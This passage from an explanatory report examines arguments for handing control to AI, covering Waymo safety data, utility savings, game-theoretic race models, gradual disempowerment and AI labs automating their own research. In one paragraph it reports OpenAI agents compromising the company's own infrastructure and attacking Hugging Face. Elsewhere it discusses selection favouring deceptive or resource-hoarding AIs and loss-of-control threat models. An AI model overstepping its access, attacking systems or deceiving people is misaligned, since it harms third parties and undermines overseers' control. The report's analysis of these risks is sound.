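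| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |

Waymo's cars were in about 3 crashes with serious injuries or deaths, where human drivers would have had about 58. These counts include crashes that were not Waymo's fault.

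Waymo gets data on its own crashes from reports that American regulators require, and data on human drivers' crashes from police records in the same areas. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which matches vehicle types, road types and locations. Waymo also gives more weight to human crashes in the districts where its cars drive most, because busy streets are more dangerous.

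Waymo compares its robotaxis with human drivers by counting crashed vehicles per mile for both. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but two crashed vehicles, or one per 100 miles. A robotaxi that drives 100 miles and hits someone else's car has the same rate. An analyst who counted crashes for the people and vehicles for the robotaxi would wrongly conclude that the robotaxi was twice as dangerous.

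It also has to allow for human crashes that nobody reports to the police. Regulators estimate that 32 per cent of crashes with injuries go unreported, and Waymo raises the human injury rate to include them. If that estimate is too high for Waymo's cities, the correction overstates Waymo's advantage. Without the correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's would still be 74 per cent lower. The figures for serious injuries and airbags do not include this correction.

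Other limits are harder to quantify. The comparison leaves out freeways, where Waymo has driven relatively little, and its cities get hardly any snow. It doesn't adjust for the time of day, although people crash more often late at night. Analysts note that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). The human average also includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so a system can beat it without driving as safely as a careful person. Hubbard notes that Waymo's cars have no passenger for nearly half of their miles in California, so there is often nobody in the car to be hurt. Waymo replies that its airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes that set off airbags have fallen by about as much as injuries.

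The advantage varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected at the human rate. For rear-end injury crashes, the figures were 88 and 169.

The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body that insurers fund. For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the incident reports that operators of driverless cars filed from 2021 to 2024, and judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22 per cent of the incidents to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 68 per cent fewer of these police-reportable crashes than human drivers in the same places, and 81 per cent fewer with injuries.

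The result for injuries is almost the same as Waymo's own. The overall result is less impressive and varies by city. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the cars' crash rate was 76 per cent lower than people's in Phoenix but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, and it was 4 per cent higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo reports 90 per cent fewer injury crashes than people have in San Francisco. The two San Francisco figures cover different years and kinds of crash, but someone who saw only Waymo's would get a much better impression of the cars.

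The number of crashes can rise while the cars get safer. Enrico (2026) reports in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet grew, but the rate per mile fell. The rate is the right figure for a person deciding whether to let a car drive, though a hospital planning its emergency department would also want to know the total.

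### Savings from advice

Companies also report large savings from AI that controls nothing. Two American power companies, NextEra Energy and Santee Cooper, described such savings in September 2026. Larson (2026), in *NextEra, Santee Cooper Point to Real Dollar Savings From AI Deployments*, reports that NextEra saved $20 million by optimising dispatch, which means choosing which power plants run and when. He also reports that Santee Cooper saved up to $100,000 an hour through better forecasting.

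Most of Santee Cooper's savings are still to come. The utility uses a Google model to forecast the weather, and therefore how much electricity its customers will need. Google Cloud (2026), which sells the tools, cites millions of dollars a year in "potential savings". The utility also expects to run its financial scenarios in up to 75 per cent less time. Utility Dive reports that the utility's finance chief, Tami Wilson, wants to "automate the routine" but not accountability or risk management.

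NextEra's $20 million saving came from work closer to running the grid. But Google Cloud describes the company's product, Optos Composer, as helping operating teams make high-stakes market decisions quickly, which counts as a recommendation in this report's opening table. Going by these descriptions, the Santee Cooper benefit came entirely from forecasting and the NextEra saving entirely from advice, so neither depended on letting an AI operate equipment.

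This is a problem for the simplest form of the performance view, because if good advice captures most of the saving, better performance is a reason to use AI but not to give it control. The case for control is strongest where commands are needed too often for people to enter them, as in Google's data centres, or where the AI replaces a person's constant attention, as in a taxi. A utility that plans tomorrow's generation once a day gains much less by removing the person who approves the plan.

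### Selective reporting and rare disasters

Almost all of this evidence comes from successful projects, and most of it from companies with something to sell. Yokogawa sponsored the Control Global article about Yokogawa's controller, Google's engineers described Google's system, and Waymo publishes its own statistics. The figures may still be accurate. Outsiders have thoroughly checked only one case, and they largely confirmed the company's figure for injuries.

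The bigger problem is that failed trials go unpublished. Suppose twenty plants try a learned controller that on average makes no difference, and that luck moves each plant's result up or down by about 10 per cent. The best of the twenty will typically show an improvement of nearly 19 per cent. If only that plant's owner presents results at a conference, the audience will hear of a striking success. Luck of this kind would not last for four years, so it can't explain the result at Yokkaichi. But an owner considering a handover needs to know how many other plants tried something similar and gave up, which a list of successes doesn't show.

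The same gap exists for driverless cars. American companies must report crashes but not miles driven, and only Waymo discloses its miles voluntarily. IIHS's researchers judged 50 crashes of Cruise cars and 10 of Zoox cars serious enough to report to the police, but nobody outside those companies can calculate crash rates from these counts. The 68 per cent therefore applies only to Waymo, and it would be a mistake to extend it to driverless cars in general, since Uber and Cruise both had serious accidents, which a later section covers. Teoh and colleagues also warn that their check cannot continue for long, because the number of incidents is growing too fast for people to read every description.

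Averages are also poor evidence about rare disasters. If accidents happen at a steady rate of r per year, the probability of having none in T years is

e^(−r × T)

This probability falls to 5 per cent when r × T is about 3. With the usual 95 per cent confidence, four years without an accident therefore rule out only rates above 3 ÷ 4, or 0.75 a year. The clean record at Yokkaichi is by itself compatible with a serious accident every 16 months on average.

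An owner would need far stronger evidence than that. Suppose a handover saves $1 million a year in steam and labour, and the worst accident would cost $500 million. By the rule at the start of this section, the handover pays only if it raises the yearly probability of that accident by less than 0.2 percentage points. Showing this from the operating record alone would take 1,500 years of operation without such an accident.

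Nobody seriously thinks the column is that dangerous, because the rest of the plant has alarms and interlocks that work whatever the AI does. Sakura said the AI "was never the only safety barrier". An owner can learn about S from the record of steam saved, but almost nothing about q, so evidence about rare accidents has to come mainly from analysing these barriers.

Waymo acknowledges that even its mileage is too small to establish whether its cars have fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. If people had one fatal crash per 100 million miles, an equally dangerous robotaxi fleet would have a 7 per cent chance of covering 271.3 million miles without any. Past averages also can't reveal a fault that has not yet appeared. A faulty software update could affect every car in a fleet, whereas one person's bad driving doesn't spread to other drivers.

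Defenders of the performance view can fairly reply that human operators don't have 1,500 years of clean records either. Owners accept people without such proof partly because they have long experience of how people fail. They are only beginning to learn how a new kind of controller fails.

### Should people hand over every decision that AI makes better?

The most extreme form of the performance view is that people should hand over any decision that AI makes better than they do. AI leaders argued about this publicly in November 2026, after Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that a version of it was common inside Anthropic. According to her unnamed sources, some employees believe that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems, meaning AI far more capable than any person.

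Proponents of this view argue that once statistics show self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, it makes sense for people to drive far less, if at all. They apply the same logic to AI more broadly: once an AI can cure diseases or prevent disasters better than anyone, refusing to give it control becomes irrational or even unethical.

Mills traced parts of this view to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In a February interview, Amodei argued for turning decisions over to AI where lives or safety depend on them, and said that society would need time to adapt. In a 2024 essay, he described a possible future economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think it makes sense to reward in people, perhaps guided by values derived from humans. But he also said that people would often want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

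Rivals objected. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea".

Amodei replied the same day that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He thought the report had confused letting AI govern society with letting it complete particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He called the first "a terrible idea", according to *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026). He said the second would often be desirable and would save many lives, but some deployments might have to slow down or stop so that people could adapt to losing jobs, according to *Anthropic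 CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026). He also thought that people may want to take part in some activities that AI does better, to keep their understanding and control of important matters, according to *阿莫迪否认主张把自由意志交给AI* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese report on his post.

He then accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, agreed with him about the slogans. Axios, which published Mills's report, stood by it.

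The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks. The February remark fits his distinction well enough, since a safety-critical case can be a task such as driving. The economy he described in his 2024 essay, which he presented only as one possibility, is harder to reconcile with the distinction because deciding who gets what is a large part of governing.

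Driverless cars are weak support for the furthest version of this view. Almost everyone agrees that fewer injuries are better, the cars repeat similar trips millions of times, human driving provides a baseline, and a city that dislikes the results can take the cars off its streets. None of this holds for distributing a country's income. People disagree about what a good distribution is, so there is no equivalent of crashes per mile, and a government can't try it a million times before committing. For many political decisions, saying that AI decides better assumes an answer to the question people are arguing about.

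Amodei's objection applies even if the AI does decide better. Society should never give up legitimacy or self-determination for the sake of "efficiency or security", he wrote, and he compared the question to old arguments for autocracy, which might also be quicker. A proponent could answer that democracies already delegate decisions to central banks and courts. But legislators can change a central bank's mandate and understand what the bank did and why. The two sides would need to settle how far people could still do both with a superintelligent system.

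Other critics doubt that AI will be limited to tasks and kept out of government. Lovely (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* that AI companies are trying to replace people with machines, and that nobody voted for this. If he is right, a society could automate one task at a time, each for a good reason, and reach an outcome its voters would have rejected.

Some people in the industry expect a handover without thinking that it would be good. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls this expectation the "silent consensus". He said in a lecture that people share it because they feel the outcome is inevitable, and he urged his audience to reject it (covered in The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026, and adapted in Ball's *The Silent Consensus*, 2026). Teslo (2026), in *Handing over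 humanity*, quotes an employee of a large AI lab who called rule by a superintelligence "not my preferred outcome" but saw no other option. These people are giving control to AI because they believe that nobody can stop the handover, not because AI performs better.

Amodei would limit AI's role in building the next generation of AI, because AI that does this too autonomously could advance faster than people can control. The Straits Times reports that by September Claude was writing more than 90 per cent of Anthropic's code and that it is speeding up the development of the next model.

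## The view that competition forces firms to hand over control

An owner can hand over control without believing the AI is ready for it. On the competition view, a firm drops human approval because a rival has done so or soon will, and the firm would rather take the risk than lose its customers. Its managers are in much the same position as the lab employee who disliked the idea of rule by a superintelligence but saw no other option. If every firm reasons this way, the result may be an outcome that none of them wanted.

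### From competing firms to gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues give the fullest version of this argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), moving from the pressure on a single firm to the position of humanity as a whole.

The pressure to hand over control begins when AI makes better and faster decisions than people about things like investment and supply chains. A freight broker, for example, matches loads with lorries. If an AI agent can quote a price in two seconds and a manager takes ten minutes to approve it, a broker that insists on approval will lose loads to one that doesn't. Kulveit and colleagues think that firms with strict human oversight could eventually become unable to compete.

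AI also has advantages of scale. A company can copy an AI for the price of the computing power, run it all night and update every copy at once, whereas an experienced broker takes years to train and can't be copied. This gives investors a reason to prefer firms that rely on AI, because they can grow without hiring. A faulty update can also reach every copy, such as every car in a robotaxi fleet, but investors focused on next year's growth may give that risk little weight.

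Lighter regulation adds to the advantage. An employer has to comply with minimum wages and safety standards and pay social security contributions, while AI has few equivalent costs. Kulveit and colleagues' claim that AI operates in a "regulatory vacuum" is too strong for a chemical plant, which has to meet process safety rules whether a person or an AI runs it. The claim fits office work better, because a firm that replaces a clerk with an agent no longer has to pay payroll taxes or follow working-time rules for that job, and it takes on few new obligations.

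The last step is falling investment in human skill. Once people expect AI to take over a job, firms spend less on training workers for it and young people avoid it. The skills then decline before the AI is ready, which makes the AI more necessary when it arrives. In Japan's petrochemical industry, which is already short of operators, a 20-year-old who reads that AI now runs a distillation column has one more reason to choose another career. This also leaves fewer people who can do the job without the AI, which affects whether an owner could later take back control.

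To explain why humanity as a whole would lose, Kulveit and colleagues add a claim about why economies and governments serve people. They think voting and consumer choice matter less than the fact that these systems have always needed people's work. About 60 per cent of American national income pays for labour, and a state that lives on workers' taxes has to keep those workers reasonably healthy and educated. If AI does the work, the state can tax AI companies' profits instead, and the companies can use their profits to influence politics and public opinion in favour of more automation. The researchers call the result *gradual disempowerment*, in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state, perhaps permanently, without any AI seizing power.

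People could lose control in this way even if every AI did exactly what its owner wanted. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is not enough to prevent this, and they say that nobody has a plausible plan for preventing it.

The argument is least certain where it moves from firms giving up control to humanity losing it. Pensioners don't work, yet they have considerable political influence because they vote and own property. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might stay rich through capital or government payments while making a smaller share of economic decisions. Whether voters would tolerate that for long depends on politics, so a theory of competition between firms can't predict it.

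### Christiano, Critch and Hendrycks

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described a slow loss of control in *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), when much of the discussion of AI risk was about a sudden takeover. He argued that machine learning is best at pursuing goals people can measure. For example, it is easier to train an AI to reduce reported crime than to reduce actual crime. In his account, the gap between what is measured and what people want matters more as AI becomes more powerful, and people gradually lose the ability to steer. Kulveit and colleagues cite him for the point that AI labour would be too fast, large and complex for people to oversee.

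Competition plays a small part in Christiano's essay, but it is central to Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes* (2021), which introduced the *production web*. In this story, software companies sell a tool that advises managers. The managers find they can let it direct their staff, and firms that do so outgrow firms that don't. The automated firms come to trade mainly with one another, in materials, machines and transport, until the whole network grows without serving any human customer and uses up resources that people need to live. Critch's main addition was to locate the danger in the process, because if someone replaced one of these firms with a better-behaved one, another firm would take over its role and the web would continue.

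In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, offers a theory of how firms could hand over control without anyone making an obviously bad decision. Natural selection operates wherever things vary, pass on their features and differ in how well they spread. AI systems meet these conditions because developers make many versions, build new ones from old ones and abandon those that customers don't want. Selection could then favour AIs that win business by deceiving people or by holding on to resources, even if their developers would prefer otherwise. One weakness of the analogy is that developers choose which systems to keep. If customers can detect deception and refuse to pay for it, the process may be closer to dog breeding than to natural selection.

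Kulveit and colleagues added the connection between the economy, culture and the state. They argue that by the time a government might step in to break up Critch's production web, it would be under the same pressures and partly dependent on the web for its income.

### Two firms and one approval step

Critch's story depends on each firm preferring automation whatever the others do. A small game shows how this can happen even when all the firms would be better off if they all held back. Two freight brokers, A and B, use AI agents to quote prices, and each must decide whether to keep human approval. The table gives A's yearly profit in millions of dollars, and B's works the same way.

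| | B keeps approval | B drops approval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A keeps approval | 50 | 30 |
| A drops approval | 65 | 40 |

If B keeps approval, A earns 65 by dropping it and 50 by keeping it. If B drops approval, A earns 40 by dropping it and 30 by keeping it. So A earns more without approval whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore drop it, and each earns 40 instead of the 50 it would have earned if both had kept it. Once both are equally fast, neither takes customers from the other, but both bear the expected cost of accidents, such as an agent booking a thousand lorries at the wrong price.

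Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A manager who has studied the whole table will still drop approval, so better information would not help. But both firms would welcome a rule requiring approval, because neither would lose customers by obeying it.

The brokers might also manage without a rule, because they meet again every year. Suppose each keeps approval for as long as the other does, and drops it for good if the other drops it. A broker that breaks this bargain gains 15 in the first year and loses 10 in every later year. If it values each year's profit at d times the profit of the year before, keeping approval is worthwhile when

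10 × d ÷ (1 − d) ≥ 15, which means d ≥ 0.6

Most firms value next year's money at far more than 60 per cent of this year's. At 90 per cent, the bargain would hold unless a broker could hide a breach for almost five years. Competition alone therefore puts less pressure on firms than the table suggests. But the bargain is more fragile in practice. A broker can keep its reviewers and tell them to accept everything, which is hard to see from outside. New entrants never agreed to the bargain, and a firm close to bankruptcy doesn't care much about later years.

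### A race with a finish line

A firm that expects a single contest to decide everything also has no reason to hold back for the sake of later years. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models such a contest, in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI.

Each of the n teams has a skill drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster, and at e = 0 it values that victory as much as its own.

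If no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, each of them chooses

s = μ ÷ (n × e), or 1 if this comes to more than 1

If every team knows everyone's skill, only the top two matter, and the leader chooses

s = (its lead over the runner-up) ÷ e, again up to 1

If the leader were any more careful than this, the runner-up would do better by cutting its own precautions and overtaking. With μ and e both set to 1, the average chance of disaster is as follows.

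| Number of teams | Nobody knows anyone's skill | Everybody knows everyone's skill |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |
| 10 | 90% | 91% |

In this example, extra rivals make the race more dangerous. A team benefits from its own precautions only if it wins, and more rivals make winning less likely, so it loses less by taking a risk. The effect is strongest when μ is small, meaning that risk-taking affects who wins more than skill does. With μ at 2, two teams that knew nothing would take full precautions even at maximum enmity.

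Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that knowing more also raises the risk. The effect is larger when the rivals dislike each other less. At e = 0.5 and μ = 1, two teams that know nothing about either team's skill take full precautions, while two teams that know each other's skill run an average risk of 42 per cent. A leader that learns it is only just ahead has to give up nearly all its precautions to stay ahead.

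This is compatible with the case of the brokers, who had to watch each other to keep their bargain. They needed to know whether people at the other brokers were still approving the quotes, whereas the harmful knowledge in the race is about skill. A rule that made firms disclose their safeguards, but not their progress, would therefore help the brokers without speeding up the race.

The race model fits AI laboratories better than it fits most firms that hand over control, because many people at the laboratories believe that the first to automate its own research will keep widening its lead over the others. In most other cases no firm can win outright, and a butadiene producer that is late to automate a distillation column can do it the next year.

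### Are firms afraid of falling behind?

Some survey evidence suggests that executives feel this pressure. In 2025 IBM surveyed 2,000 chief executives, and 64 per cent said that the risk of falling behind led them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understood the value. The executives surveyed also reported that only about a quarter of their AI projects had delivered the return they expected. IBM sells AI, and it asked about investment rather than control. An executive afraid of falling behind might buy only advisory tools.

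Orders from management are a more concrete sign. Meta wanted agents to assist with 55 per cent of code changes in certain groups by the end of 2025, according to internal documents described in TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code*. Such a target gives engineers a reason to use an agent whether or not it helps with the task, which counts somewhat against the performance view. But a manager who believes the tool is better might also set a target, to help people break old habits.

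The fear is clearest at Google. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Google DeepMind had lost ground to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that its Gemini 3.5 Pro model had missed three release deadlines. According to the AI newsletter Turing Post, which cited The Information, Google co-founder Sergey Brin told staff in a memo to "urgently bridge the gap in agentic execution" and to turn Google's models into "primary developers". In an earlier memo, he wrote that the final race to human-level AI was "afoot" and called for 60-hour weeks. TechSpot reports that some DeepMind teams have had permission to use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

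Investors push in the same direction. Alphabet, Google's parent company, plans to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure in 2026 (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Jasjeet Sekhon, DeepMind's chief strategy officer, told a conference in Berkeley that justifying the industry's spending would require *recursive self-improvement*, meaning AI that helps to build better versions of itself. He called it a "key part of the investment thesis" (*Google DeepMind Exec Says Unprecedented Capex Is Actually a Bet On ‘RSI’*). A company that has raised or spent money on this expectation can't easily keep people in charge of every step of its research.

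The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows what can happen to a firm that holds back. When Anthropic refused to allow lethal autonomous warfare, it became like the broker that keeps human approval while a rival takes the business, except that the Pentagon also punished it deliberately.

In the industrial handovers at Google's data centres and at Yokkaichi, by contrast, the operators wanted to be rid of a chore and did not fear that a competitor's controls would respond faster. Competition is probably a stronger reason to hand over control in software, trading and AI research, where a delay of minutes or weeks loses business, than in plants that make the same product for decades.

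This evidence doesn't include a firm that judged an AI unfit for control and gave it control anyway because of a rival. Brin's memo shows that the pressure existed, but not what the engineers thought of the models they were told to rely on. Researchers could come closer with an experiment in which they pay managers to run competing firms, let them drop an approval step, and vary only whether the managers can see that their rivals have dropped theirs.

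### AI laboratories and their own research

AI laboratories are the closest thing to a live test of this view, since they compete hard, worry publicly about the danger and are giving AI a growing part in building its successors. *When AI Builds AI*, by Toner, Beers and colleagues, describes a workshop where some participants saw this growing role as the beginning of fully automated research, which people might struggle to understand or control. Others saw it as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

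Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, supports the more cautious reading. Google found no significant end-to-end acceleration of its AI research and development. Some parts of the work were becoming automated, but people were still involved. The News International gives the figures behind this:

- AI wrote more than 75 per cent of the lab's production code.
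- The share of code changes with about 75 per cent AI involvement rose from nearly 44 per cent in April to 91 per cent in September.
- Around 88 per cent of code changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from a person.

So the AI was writing most of the code while a person kept directing it. This helps explain how AI could write so much code without making research as a whole much faster. If writing code takes up 30 per cent of the time on a research project and AI cuts that to nothing, the project still takes 70 per cent as long as before, and longer if people have to keep stepping in. The volume of code AI writes is therefore weak evidence of how much control it has or how fast research is progressing. The same caution applies to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to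 2025.

A few weeks later, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more confident. In an interview published on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities and credited it with improving the lab's position against competitors (Faridi, 2026, *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement*). By then Google had released four Gemini 4 models in five weeks.

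Both statements can be true. AI might contribute to many improvements while research as a whole goes no faster, if the remaining improvements are getting harder to find. Conditions may also have changed during the autumn. The statements also had different audiences. A large acceleration in a safety report would raise questions about whether the safeguards were still sufficient, whereas investors who share Sekhon's thesis want to hear that AI is improving itself. The October figures are more informative because they are counts. Kavukcuoglu also promised that Google would maintain human oversight but, as far as the News International reports, did not say which decisions people would keep.

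According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, people still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. By mid-August, agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in the research organisation, but very little of their output was high-level planning. They still needed help with longer jobs. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

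According to OpenAI's November update, its agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help, and 79 per cent of checks on training runs. But they failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks on the software that runs the company's models (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). OpenAI seems to be handing over the work that AI does well and keeping the rest, which is what the performance view predicts.

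The case that competition forces firms to hand over control rests more on what the people in charge say about the pace. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the labs had shared safety standards, and he wanted governments and outside auditors to enforce those standards. Yet he also saw the need to build defences against dangerous AI as a strong argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) calls this argument circular. It does at least describe a race, since part of the reason for building powerful AI is that other people will build it too.

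Like Pachocki, employees of the leading Western labs want outside help. They have asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reports in his newsletter that the signatories include chief scientists and co-founders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* puts their number at more than 1,350. The brokers would ask for the same thing, because each would keep approval if the other had to, but neither wants to go first. A sceptic could reply that signing a statement requires no sacrifice, and that a lab in the lead gains if everyone has to slow down.

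OpenAI has also proposed a law requiring companies to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. Voters and regulators would learn a lot from this, but so would rivals. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, this kind of knowledge makes a race more dangerous, because each lab would find out how close the others were. Publishing safeguards and incidents alongside progress would also give the labs something to bargain over.

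### If unreliable control loses money

One objection is that an AI that makes expensive mistakes gives a firm no competitive advantage. If broker B's agents keep booking lorries at the wrong price, broker A can keep its approval step and wait for B's customers to leave. On this view, firms lose out by handing over control too early as well as too late, so self-interest leads them to hand over about as much control as the AI's performance justifies.

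AI research offers some support. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether leading models could discover a new training technique on their own. They compared the results with a technique that human researchers had recently published and that the models had never seen. Given thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, the models achieved at best 15 per cent of that technique's gains. This is an early result based on a single technique, but it suggests that a lab that replaced its researchers with AI models today would fall behind.

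Mistakes have also set OpenAI back. In July 2026 it discovered that its agents had compromised its own research infrastructure, and agents also attacked another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI shut down part of its training system and paused for two weeks reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment. Competition therefore does not always prevent a lab from slowing down.

But little of the computing power seems to have stayed idle for long. On 7 August, OpenAI put further restrictions on Astra, its newest model, because of evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, OpenAI's computing power for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent. Its researchers used about 85 per cent of the freed computing power for other models. OpenAI accepted a delay to Astra, but was releasing it by early September.

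The competition argument survives the objection only if the firm that hands over control does not bear the full cost of its mistakes. Economists call harm that falls on other people an *externality*. Suppose that a broker's agents, acting without approval, cause accidents with an expected cost of 32 a year, and that the broker pays half of this while hauliers and other road users pay the rest. The profits of 65 and 40 in the table already include the broker's 16. If it also had to pay the other 16, they would fall to 49 and 24. Keeping approval, which earns 50 or 30, would then be the better choice whatever the rival did. The dilemma therefore exists only because others pay part of the cost, and liability law could remove it by making the broker pay the full amount.

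Rare accidents can have a similar effect even when the firm would pay for all the damage. If firms that drop approval each have a 2 per cent chance of a ruinous accident every year, about 90 per cent of them will get through five years unharmed. By then they will have taken customers from careful rivals, some of which will have gone out of business before the first accident. Managers and investors will have seen nine successes for every failure. Competition works quite well against frequent, visible errors such as wrong prices, but much too late against disasters of this kind.

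A firm may also accept losses now in order to learn. Google's cooling system, for example, saved more energy as it collected more data. While a rival waits for AI to become reliable, the early firm's AI may become reliable by learning from data that the rival doesn't have.

The objection is weakest against Kulveit and colleagues, because the harm they describe doesn't come from accidents. Unreliable AI slows the shift of control from people to AI, and every improvement in reliability removes a reason to keep people involved. A freight broker whose AI agents never misprice a load has no commercial reason to pay anyone to approve the quotes.

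## The view that liability, regulation and caution hold handovers back

A power company that takes ten minutes to approve a switching order doesn't lose customers to a faster rival, because most have no other supplier. But if the company lets an AI do the switching and the AI blacks out a city, the company will have to answer to a regulator and probably to a court. On the restraint view, operations where mistakes do serious harm are usually more like power switching than freight broking, so people keep control of them for years after the technology would allow a handover.

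Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make the fullest case for this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed a great deal but over decades. They distinguish three stages, in which researchers invent AI methods, companies build products that use them, and organisations adopt those products. A laboratory can speed up invention without speeding up adoption much, and they think most of the benefits and risks arise only when someone uses the AI.

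Narayanan and Kapoor's first evidence for slow adoption is their earlier list of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who is likely to reoffend or which child is at risk of maltreatment. Most of these systems used simple, decades-old statistical models, and none used transformers, the type of model behind today's chatbots. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute much of the delay to safety, because a complex model is harder to test for every condition in which it will be used.

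A sepsis detection tool from the hospital software company Epic seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which are used to treat sepsis, so its test results partly relied on diagnoses doctors had already made. The example counts slightly against the restraint view, since hospitals were already using the tool when these faults appeared. But the tool only gave advice, and a hospital that had dealt with those false alarms would be wary of letting such a tool order treatment.

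An AI also can't learn quickly by trial and error where errors have serious consequences. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, learned to beat any human at chess by playing against itself for a few hours. Driverless cars also improved through repeated practice, but this took more than two decades because safety limited how far each round of testing could go beyond the last. Organisations are slow to change as well. Electric power did little to raise factories' productivity for almost 40 years, until owners redesigned the buildings and the work around production lines.

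Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect firms to hold back largely out of self-interest. In their view, an AI has to work reliably on less critical tasks before firms give it more critical ones, much as the AI at Yokkaichi proposed valve positions for six months before it set them. They think poorly controlled AI will be "too error prone to make business sense", and want regulation to fill the gaps the market leaves. They exclude military AI, so the Pentagon's demands on Anthropic don't count against their argument.

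### Why they don't rely on human approval

Narayanan and Kapoor expect that making a person approve everything the AI does, as a cautious firm might, will fail in most settings. Either the person will approve actions without really checking them, or the firm will lose out to a less safe competitor.

Suppose a freight broker's AI agents produce 2,000 quotes a day and a proper review takes ten minutes. Reviewing them all would take 333 hours, or about 42 people working eight-hour days, and a rival without those reviewers could charge less. A single reviewer would have about 14 seconds per quote, too little time to do much more than click "accept".

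They prefer methods from safety engineering and computer security, such as audits before and during use, monitoring that calls in a person when something looks wrong, automatic stops at set thresholds, narrow permissions, and designs that make actions reversible. Several of these are forms of hard limits or fallbacks. A plant could adopt all of them and still have an AI moving its valves all day. The restraint they predict is therefore compatible with a lot of closed-loop control, because it limits what the AI can do more than it keeps people operating the controls.

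### What liability does to the decision

The brokers in the prisoner's dilemma dropped human approval partly because other people paid for half of the accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor think races to cut safety have usually worked this way, citing American steamboats, mines, meatpacking plants, garment factories and early aviation. Companies could leave much of the cost of accidents to customers and workers, who could not easily judge whether a product or workplace was safe. The races ended once regulation made the companies bear that cost. Narayanan and Kapoor see the same pattern among makers of driverless cars.

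A calculation shows why this can work and where it fails. Suppose a firm would save $2 million a year by letting an AI control a process. The handover creates a 1 per cent annual chance of an accident that would cost the firm $50 million and other people $250 million.

| Situation | Accident cost the firm expects, per year | Firm's expected gain from the handover | Firm's choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
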